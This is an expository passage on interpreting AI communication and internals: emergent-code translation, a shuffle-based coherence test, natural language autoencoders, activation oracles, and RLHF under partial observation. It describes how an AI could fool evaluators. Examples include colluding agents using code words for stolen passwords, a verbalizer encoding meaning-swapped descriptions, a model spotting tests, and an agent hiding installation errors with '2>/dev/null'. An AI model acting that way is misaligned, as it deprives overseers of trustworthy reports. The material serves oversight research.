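Levy and colleagues translated messages from the same kind of picture-matching game that Vanderplaetse and colleagues studied. Their sender used six symbols from a set of 64, and their receiver had to pick the right photograph out of ten. The researchers made four versions of the game by changing the nine wrong photographs. If the right one showed a giraffe, the others were random photographs, more giraffes, other animals, or pictures from nine different categories, depending on the version. Receivers chose correctly between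 71% and 80% of the time.

The researchers then trained a translator in three steps:

1. They started with a language model trained on a large amount of English.
2. They trained it further on the agents' messages, so that one network could handle both.
3. They had it translate English into the code and back, and the code into English and back, and trained it to recover the original. It also practiced repairing sentences with missing or shuffled words.

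No step matches a message with its English equivalent, so translating a message into English and back can succeed even when the English is wrong. Reconstruction has the same weakness as a check on descriptions of a model's activations.

The best translations came from the game with nine categories. They scored 9.21 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Translations of messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. Translations of Chinese photo captions by the same method scored 5.65, but the system had fewer captions to learn from. All these scores are low compared with those for ordinary translation between human languages.

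The comparison with untrained agents makes the result look stronger than it is. Translations of the untrained agents' messages contained no word sequences from the English captions used in training, so they hardly resembled captions. A real caption of the wrong photograph would share phrases like "a man on a" with the right one. Some of the 9.21 may therefore come from caption-like phrasing. Levy and colleagues also used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Their best translations scored 0.19, a little over a quarter of the way from the untrained agents' 0.15 to the real captions' 0.29.

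Individual translations could be fluent but wrong. For a photograph of a laptop and another monitor on a table, the system gave "A table with a laptop and a mouse." It translated a Chinese caption about two zebras as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field."

The experiment still depended on observation in two ways. First, the translator learned from English captions of photographs from the same collection the agents were looking at, so the English covered the right subjects. Nobody has a collection of English texts about whatever whales discuss. Second, BLEU scored each translation by its best match among five captions, which people had written while looking at the photographs. Without the photographs or the captions, the translation about elephants would have looked like a good one.

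The results also fit poorly with the theory that richer languages are easier to translate. The game with other animals produced the most varied messages and the worst translations, with a BLEU score of 6.08. But the theorems concern the number of links between the things a language describes, not the number of symbols it uses. They also assume that someone can find the most plausible translator. Goldwasser and colleagues did this in their simulations by trying every candidate, which is infeasible for a real language.

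### The shuffle test

A translator of whale calls may produce fluent English that is wrong. In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) propose a test that needs only the English. The translator works on one turn of the conversation at a time, without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled, and says which version makes more sense. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the original order, so guessing gives 0.5 on average.

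A translator that makes everything up should score about 0.5, because its inventions have nothing to do with each other. A good translator of a complex conversation should score higher. In an imagined whale conversation, a young whale asks to dive, its mother says they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the young whale replies that it was fifty. The reply would make no sense if it came before the mother's remark. But a perfect translator can also score 0.5 if the animals have little to say, as with cows that only repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", because their calls would make sense in any order.

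Paradise and colleagues tested this on human languages, for which they could check the answers. They took 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little text online, and had 15 OpenAI models translate the first six paragraphs of each, one paragraph at a time. Six paragraphs can be shuffled into 719 wrong orders, so the researchers sampled ten. GPT-5 compared the original order with each shuffled one twice, with their positions swapped the second time. On real English articles, it recognized the original order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5. The researchers also ran a test with ten languages that GPT-5 invented for imaginary aliens. In that test, they gave the translators a description of each language and its speakers, and shuffled sentences instead of paragraphs.

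GPT-4 separately scored each translation against an English reference. The table shows the correlation between these scores and the shuffle test's, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| What the researchers compared | Wikipedia | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average scores of the languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For single Wikipedia translations, the correlation was only 0.54. Some of the difference is noise, since each score used only ten shuffles and the English articles were not exact translations. But the test is clearly better for ranking translators than for judging whether to trust a particular text.

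The test is at its best with an article in Santali, a language of India, about a disused railway line in Patna. When asked to translate the whole article at once, GPT-3.5 wrote at length about wild animals, and GPT-4 about a religion. GPT-3.5's paragraph-by-paragraph translation included a forest fire, a rebellion, and a thirsty crow dropping stones into a pot, and no judge could put these passages in a natural order.

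GPT-5 found the railway line, but in its translation passenger service *began* in 1974, while in the English article it *continued until* 1974. (The Santali article may itself differ from the English one.) The test catches inventions that do not fit together, but either sentence would fit in the same place, so shuffling the paragraphs would probably not reveal the mistake. It would probably also miss other coherent errors, such as consistently swapping "left" and "right" or moving the whole Welsh food chain down a step.

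A translator could get a perfect score while understanding almost nothing. If each turn began with a number, translating only the numbers would be enough to restore the order. Paradise and colleagues expect people to notice this by reading the output. A translator that recognizes opening paragraphs and makes up a suitable introduction would be harder to spot. The test also uses one observation, the order in which the messages were sent.

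According to Ynetnews' *Talking to animals as people fantasize*, the Israeli researchers Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi argue that AI-generated animal calls lack context and that scientists need controlled experiments to see how animals respond. Paradise and colleagues reply that playing sounds to animals can harm them, and that passive recording may be much cheaper. They calculate that if a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, spending a quarter of the budget on recordings could produce a translator whose loss is within about 0.05 of the one found by experiments. But loss here means whatever the chosen test measures, which for the shuffle test is incoherence, so the calculation does not guarantee that the translations are correct.

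### When the speaker is an AI

All of this assumes that the code stays the same while the interpreter collects messages. Levy and colleagues found that the translator succeeded on different photographs for agents from different training runs, which suggests that each run had produced its own code. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, measured the difference directly. Their flying robot sees which of four areas contains a goal and sends one of four symbols to a vehicle on the ground. Robots that had trained together succeeded 98% of the time, but only 14% of the time when paired with partners from different runs. Renaming the symbols was not enough to fix this, because even the best matching Chauhan and Bera could construct between codes left at least 77% of the gap. An interpreter who pools messages from several versions of an AI system may therefore be trying to translate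 several codes as if they were one.

The amount of common ground depends on the AI. A language model has learned from human text, so it probably shares far more with English speakers than a whale does. But the vectors it passes to another model may describe steps in a calculation that English has no words for. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss the same problem with whale sonar, and suggest that their mermaid might have to write "(something about echolocation)".

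The method can also fail when the AI knows more than people do, because a language model trained on human writing may rate some true messages as implausible. A few such messages would do little harm, since the method adds up plausibility over all the messages. But if the model rates a whole subject as implausible, the method will favor a translation that makes the AI sound conventional, and evaluators would lose the messages they most needed to understand.

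An AI that wanted to mislead its evaluators could exploit this preference. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that one of their proofs requires the plausible texts to be drawn at random *after* the set of translators is fixed. Someone who already knew which texts were plausible could swap them with each other, which would make the translation badly wrong but no less plausible. An AI that knows English and invents its own code is well placed to do this. Two agents could call stolen passwords "invoices" and the server that receives them "the accounts department". Their conversation would read as routine office business in a sensible order, so it would pass the shuffle test.

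A perfectly translated statement can still be false. If one agent tells another in code that all the tests passed, when three failed, the correct translation is "all the tests passed". That translation will also fit the rest of the conversation if the other agent believes the message and releases the software. To find out that the statement is false, the evaluator has to see the test results.

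## Turning a language model's internal activations into text

An evaluator who suspects that two agents are using "invoices" to mean stolen passwords could examine the agents' internal activity instead of their messages. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every word or piece of a word (a *token*), each layer passes the next one a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*. Activations are messages inside a single model, and they can contain information that has not yet appeared in its output, such as a rhyme it will use in the next line of a poem.

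An evaluator with access to the model can copy every activation and can usually read the text that produced it. But nobody has a reference translation of the activations. Andreas and colleagues could look up where a car was when its network sent a vector, but nobody has a record of whether a chatbot had guessed that its user was Russian.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one whose compressed form is English text. They published it in May 2026 at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study:

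- The *verbalizer* receives a fixed instruction, with the activation inserted where one token would normally go. It writes four or five short passages describing the activation.
- The *reconstructor* reads this description without seeing the activation, and produces a list of numbers that should match it.

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions of many activations, and training favors the ones that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstructor meanwhile practices on the same descriptions. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

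FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is an activation, *ĥ* is its reconstruction and *h̄* is the average of all the activations. The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore start with examples from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and lists what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet stops. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. This training brings the score to 0.3 or 0.4 before reinforcement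 learning begins, and a penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the same style. The descriptions therefore start out as Claude's guesses, based only on the text, about what another model represents.

### Tests with known answers

The hardest test was an auditing game using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had read invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, and had then learned to exploit many of them without admitting it. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the documents said reward models liked it. An AI auditor had to find the reason for the odd behavior. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The choice of layer also mattered, since the text produced by autoencoders trained on a later layer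 did not mention reward models at all.

Another test checked whether the descriptions were related to the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit at the end of that line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

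On simpler questions, such as what the text is about, answers based on the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations were right 83% of the time before reinforcement learning and 86% afterward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the text itself would probably do well on these questions too, so they used the questions mainly to track progress during training.

The descriptions also contain many invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A judge that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions either contradicted the text or had no support in it. For example, one text gave a performer's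 real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". A claim without support in the text can still be correct, as when it describes a rhyme the model is planning but hasn't yet written, but the two wrong names are almost certainly errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and that claims repeated at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

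### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructor needs text that identifies the activation, and that a text can do this without describing the activation correctly. Similarly, a cloakroom ticket is enough to get the right coat back, even though it doesn't show what the coat looks like.

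Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a short proof. Let σ be any rule that replaces each possible text with a different one and can be undone. Suppose the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it before reading. Writing AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, the result is

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(*h*)))) = AR(AV(*h*))

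The reconstruction is identical, so the score is too. Even the highest score therefore cannot rule out that σ swaps "rewarded" and "penalized", which would lead a person reading the description to believe the opposite of what it should convey.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but a consistent swap of two meanings would survive translation. Editing a description and watching how the model responds is a better check. In one experiment, the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers, as it should if the words have their ordinary meaning. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have acted like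 a new instruction. If so, the experiment would show how the reconstructor's numbers affect the model, but not whether the original activation contained a belief about rewards.

The proof shows only that a wholesale swap could happen, and the starting examples in ordinary English make one unlikely. More realistically, training may allow false details. Denamganaï cites an experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B that tested this by changing the starting examples. One autoencoder started from Claude's usual guesses, and the other started from guesses in which the researchers had told Claude to make every statement false. They then had a model judge how many of the claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

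| Starting examples | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, though one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Their reconstructions may have been similar because the false examples still quoted the last word of each text correctly, which helps a lot with reconstruction. False details can also help if they vary with the text in a regular way. Training kept falsehoods that helped identify the activation, and it made the normal autoencoder's claims *less* plausible. When the researchers instead added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting example, it disappeared within 100 training steps, because it took up space and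 was the same for every activation.

This was one small model with limited training data, and results differ between studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training on Claude models. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

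The score can also fail to reward true information. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation points in one of four directions (north, south, east or west) with equal probability. A description that narrows it down to east or west is informative. But east and west average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before, and including the information doesn't raise the verbalizer's score.

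Denamganaï also tested how much a reader can learn from the descriptions, and found them good for identifying a conversation but poor for settling what had happened in it. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account and then changed one or two details to make false ones, for example by turning "trademark" into "copyright". A judge had to rank the true account first. A score of 0% means the judge did no better than with evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. For Qwen, judges using the description or the activation scored 58% to 74% when the alternatives came from other conversations. When the alternatives were the altered accounts, a judge reading the description scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Google's Gemma, while a judge reading the conversation itself scored at least 92%.

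One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a judge reward claims that the text confirmed and penalize those it contradicted, for the last 50 steps of training. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can also check only claims about the text, which an evaluator could have checked anyway. It is harder to tell whether the improvement carries over to claims about the model's reasoning.

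### Training on questions with known answers

An *activation oracle* is a model that learns from correct answers instead of reconstructions. It receives activations and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations. They had the text in every case, so they knew the answers.

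Some of what the oracles learned carries over to facts that are missing from the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles had not been trained on activations from these models, but they named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind, including questioning the model.

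Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found much less of this on other tasks. In their most telling test, a model worked on a mathematics problem that either included all the necessary information or left some out. The researchers picked out 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in both situations but with different activations. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing. It seemed to recover the nearby words, as more than half of its training examples had trained it to do, and answer from those.

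Some of the poor results may come from the scoring. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles often answer "no" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle was right only 50% of the time. But it leaned more strongly toward "yes" for a case of flattery than for an honest one 83% of the time. Jakkli and colleagues had used the same kind of ranking in their flattery test and got only 60%, though with just 20 prompts.

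Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, but their oracles still frequently invented details. Asking repeatedly helped. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47% of the time. In the 19% of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94% were right. Agreement is useful evidence when the errors are random, but it would not help with an error that the oracle makes every time.

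An oracle can also guess an answer from the question. If an evaluator asks whether the model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle could plausibly say "yes" without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to an autoencoder's description that mentions Russian without anyone asking about it.

### Do the descriptions contain more than the input text?

A correct answer could come from the activation, from the text that the activation encodes, or from what the describing model already knows. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tried to separate these sources in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025). They call information *privileged* if someone can get it only by looking inside the model.

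In the control condition, the describing model received the original text and a question about a fact, such as a country's currency, but no activations. With Llama 3.1, this text-only version was right 64% of the time, the same as a describing model trained to read activations. With Ministral, the text-only version did better, at 68% against 61%. A high score on these questions therefore could not show that the answers drew on information from the activations.

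The researchers then invented people and trained only the target model on facts about them. The describing model could answer correctly only by guessing from the name or by reading the target's activations. The table gives the share of correct answers about each person's country.

| Facts the target model learned | Text only | With activations |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the person's name | 36% | 72% |
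| The same facts, shuffled among the people | 2% | 3% |
| Made-up names and made-up facts | 0% | 0% |

The 72% is less impressive once the facts no longer match the names. The text-only model was also at a disadvantage, because it gave longer answers and only the first 20 tokens counted. Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment, so that the describing model knew the made-up facts and the target did not. A faithful description should have contained none of these facts, but the trained describing model gave answers that matched them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so luck could explain some of the matches, but probably not the higher figures.

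Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test, since the original data were not public. Their oracles for open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained model, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. They argue that even a perfect reader might not score much higher, because the target models' knowledge was fragile. The models could state the facts when asked openly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The secret-word test also supports the reply, because the oracle came from the original model and had never learned the secrets. These results show that oracles can report some privileged information, though most of the answers were still wrong.

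Bazzani and Mossing applied a similar control to natural language autoencoders. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions contained information that the model could not report directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. The extra information matters most when there is no stronger model to read the text, as when the system under evaluation is the strongest one.

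The same question applies to the auditing game. The verbalizer there began as a copy of the suspect model, so it had also learned from the invented documents about reward models. It may have drawn on that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the suspect has learned, since the copy learned the same things, but it does matter to one who wants to know what the suspect was representing at a particular moment.

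### What an evaluator can learn from them

These methods are most attractive when neither the text nor the model's answer settles a question, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports that descriptions showed this suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Since nobody could check what the model believed, the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and the suspicion became less frequent or stayed the same. When they pushed the activations toward or away from the idea of a test, the suspicion rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only registered an artificial style of prompt would have changed in the same way. The experiments support the claim that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they provide less evidence about whether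 it believes it is being tested.

A researcher can sometimes check a description by rerunning the model. Denamganaï put hints in prompts and removed them to see whether the answer changed. A simple classifier trained on the activations could tell when a hint had caused the answer, but the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations never mentioned the hint. An evaluator therefore can't rule out a problem just because a description contains nothing suspicious.

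Even a perfect description of a model's activations would be evidence about the model, which can be wrong about the world. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return a wrong answer, 492. Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. An evaluator who couldn't do the sum would learn from the descriptions that Claude had disregarded the tool, but not which number was right.

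An early version of the same model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, apparently because the model had picked up on faint and misleading cues about the user's native language. The descriptions would have misled anyone who took them as information about the user, but the researchers used them as information about the model and traced the problem to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English and left the answer in the original language.

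## Human ratings based on an incomplete installation log

In RLHF, the message to be interpreted is a human rater's preference between two runs of an AI agent, and the training algorithm has to infer from it what the rater wants. The usual algorithm assumes that the rater saw everything that happened. Lang and colleagues worked out what goes wrong when the rater saw only part of it.

In the main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer. It first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip. It can then try to install CUDA, which programs need to run calculations on the chip. The rater sees only a log. A successful CUDA installation adds a message to the log, and a failed one normally adds an error. But the agent can add "2>/dev/null" to its command, which discards error messages. After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing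 the drivers.

| What happens | What the log contains | True value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 |
| CUDA installs | Drivers installed, CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the error is visible | Drivers installed, error | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | Drivers installed | −4 − *r* |

The penalty *r* is how much the rater dislikes the hiding itself. An attempt that discards errors but succeeds has the same value, 11, and produces the same log as any other success.

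### What the ratings seem to ask for

The value of a run is its *return* G, the sum of the rewards R for the states it passes through. For a run **s** with states *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on,

G(**s**) = Σ γ^*t* × R(*s_t*)

The discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less, but here it is 1.

The rater's beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each possible log and a column for each possible run. The entry B(**s** | **o**) is the probability the rater gives to run **s** after reading log **o**. Multiplying B by G gives the return that the rater expects from each log:

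(B·G)(**o**) = Σ B(**s** | **o**) × G(**s**)

If O(**s**) is the log that run **s** produces, then the run's *apparent return* is

G_obs(**s**) = (B·G)(O(**s**))

Lang and colleagues assume that raters usually choose the log with the higher expected return, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. An algorithm designed as if raters saw the whole run treats each choice as a comparison of the runs themselves. With enough comparisons, it learns G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. It then trains the agent to follow the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average apparent return, J_obs, rather than the one the rater wanted, which has the highest average true return, J.

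### When hiding the error starts to pay

Suppose CUDA has a 50% chance of installing and *r* is 1. An open attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average. An attempt that hides errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, and stopping after the drivers is worth 1. The agent should therefore make an open attempt.

Now suppose that a rater who reads only "drivers installed" believes with probability *h* that the agent has hidden a failure. The apparent return of this log is (1 − *h*) × 1 + *h* × (−5), or 1 − 6*h*. A log with an error has an apparent return of −4. Hiding a failure therefore pays as long as 1 − 6*h* is greater than −4, which means as long as *h* is below 5/6, or about 83%. For any penalty, the condition is

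*h* < 5 / (5 + *r*)

A rater can thus be quite suspicious and still teach the agent to hide its errors. At *h* = 50%, the short log has an apparent return of −2, which is better than the −4 for an admitted failure. The policy of hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, compared with 3.5 for the open attempt. A rater who objects more strongly to hiding can prevent it with less suspicion. With a penalty of 20, the threshold for suspicion falls to 20%. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with many combinations of penalty and belief, the agents switched from hiding to open attempts exactly where the formula predicts.

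The calculation keeps *h* fixed while the agent's behavior changes. If the rater knew that this agent always tries to install CUDA and always hides its errors, the rater would know from a missing message that the installation had failed. The apparent value of hiding would then drop to its true value of 3. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for any rater who knows the agent's policy and applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic. Like the garage's customer, a rater who sees only logs can't learn the agent's habits.

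### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Raters' overestimation error on a run is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and their underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). A bar over the letter means the average over all the runs a policy produces. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behavior by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best.

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher Ē⁺ than the reference and also a higher J_obs. It makes raters overestimate it more, and it looks better to them.
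- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower Ē⁻ than the reference and also a lower J. It makes raters underestimate it less, but at a cost in true return.

Hiding errors is a case of deceptive inflation. Half the agent's attempts fail, and each failure looks 3 points better than it is (−2 instead of −5), so its Ē⁺ is 1.5. An attempt that leaves errors visible has an Ē⁺ of 0. The definition does not require the agent to intend anything, or even to represent the rater.

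Overjustification appears when CUDA is unlikely to install and the rater is very suspicious. Suppose that the chance of success is 10%, *h* is 90% and *r* is still 1. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, but the rater values the resulting log at 1 − 5.4 = −4.4. An open attempt has an expected return of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and the rater's average estimate is also −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail, only because a visible failure proves that the agent has hidden nothing. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail. The advisor ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

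Making the rater more trusting would not fix this version of the task. An attempt that hides errors produces either a visible success or the same log as stopping, so it always looks better than stopping, whatever the rater believes. The result is hidden failures if the rater is trusting and pointless attempts if the rater is suspicious.

### Why one of the two must happen

Theorem 4.5 generalizes these examples. It covers RLHF with unlimited comparisons from the kind of raters described above, and it assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If a policy π_obs is optimal for J_obs but not for J, and a policy π* is optimal for J but not for J_obs, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

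The proof is short. In any single run, at least one of the two errors is zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over runs gives

Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J

The policy π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so the right side is larger for π_obs. The left side must be larger too, which requires a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. A higher Ē⁺ with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ with the lower J is overjustification.

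*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls the difference J_obs − J the *evaluation error* and states that a worse policy can look optimal only if this error is favorable enough to make up for the return the policy loses. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, hiding errors lowers the true return by 0.5 points and raises the evaluation error by 1.5 points, so it looks 1 point better.

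Raters cannot always avoid the problem by choosing differently, as Lang and colleagues show with a counterexample involving three actions. Action *c* is the best. Its result usually looks identical to that of *b*, but *c* occasionally goes wrong and leads to the result of *a*. If the raters favor what they see after *b*, training selects *b*, because *b* produces that appearance every time and *c* does not. If they favor what they see after *a*, training selects *a*. No pattern of preferences between the two appearances makes the agent choose *c*.

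### What the ratings leave open when the belief is known

The algorithm could instead take the rater's limited view into account. Suppose the developers know B exactly. They can then learn the expected return of every log, B·G, from the ratings, and have to work backward to G. This fails if some change G′ to the returns leaves the expected return of every log the same, meaning that B·G′ = 0, because G + G′ would then fit the ratings just as well as G.

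Part of B for the CUDA example shows how this can happen. The rater cannot tell whether a successful installation came from an open attempt or from one that would have hidden an error, and in this example assigns each a 50% probability.

| Log after the drivers | Success, open attempt | Success, errors discarded | Failure, open attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | 1 |

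Let G′ lower the return of the first column by 10, raise that of the second by 10 and leave the third unchanged. The top row gives 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0, and the bottom row also gives 0. Both kinds of success have a true return of 11, but the ratings are equally consistent with returns of 1 and 21. An algorithm that chose 1 and 21 would value hiding errors at 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 and the open attempt at −1.5. It would train the agent to hide its errors even though it had the right model of the rater.

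The changes with B·G′ = 0 form the *kernel* of B, written ker B. Not every change in the kernel is possible, because returns are sums of rewards for states, and the same state can occur in many runs. The matrix Γ computes these sums. It has a row for each run and a column for each state, and each entry counts how often the state occurs in the run. The *image* of Γ, im Γ, contains all the returns that some set of rewards can produce. The ratings leave open the changes in both the kernel and the image, ker B ∩ im Γ, which Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*. The change in the table belongs to it because the two kinds of success are separate states in their model and can each have any reward.

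The paper's second example has no ambiguity. The agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log shows only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as stopping after Python. A "--verbose" option would report the success but also fill the log with text the rater would rather not read. The best policy is to install NumPy with the default log, but ordinary RLHF never finds it here. If the chance of success is 50% and the penalty for the extra text is 1, a rater who is more than 30% confident that silence means success teaches the agent to stop after Python and get credit for installing NumPy. A less confident rater teaches it to use the verbose option.

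Knowing B solves this problem. The run that stops after Python consists of states that also occur in other runs, and the rater can identify all of those runs from their logs. The ratings of those runs therefore determine the value of stopping. If a rater who is 90% confident of a silent success values the short log 4.5 points above stopping, a success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points more than stopping.

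Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of RLHF on a simulated rater in four settings where the ordinary kind fails. The penalty was 1 throughout.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the belief | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that a short log hides a failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Open attempt |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that a short log hides a failure | Open attempt | Stop | Stop |
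| NumPy, 50% | 90% that a short log means success | Stop | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% that a short log means success | Verbose installation | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |

Modeling the belief gave the best policy in three of the four settings. The theory guarantees the two NumPy results. The researchers attribute the success with CUDA to luck, because the ambiguity remained and the algorithm happened to settle on harmless returns.

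The algorithm also had the simulated rater's exact beliefs, which nobody has for a real person. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the returns. A larger problem is that people do not hold probabilities over every possible sequence of states in a complicated task, so there may be no true B to find.

### Crediting feedback to what the rater believed

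Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace the probabilities with a model closer to how people think. They assume that a person judges a run by its *features*, such as whether a program is simple or has a security hole. If a rater praised the robot hand because it seemed to be holding the object, training should reward holding the object, not getting in front of the camera.

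In their model, a person puts a fixed value on each feature. The true return of a run is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The rating is the same sum, weighted by how strongly the person *believes* each feature is present. An algorithm given the person's beliefs can use the ratings to solve for the values, then apply them to the features that are actually present.

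In one of their examples, a reviewer sees all of the code but misses a vulnerability in block 4, so the limitation is competence rather than access. The table gives the strength of each feature as the reviewer perceives it.

| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
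| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

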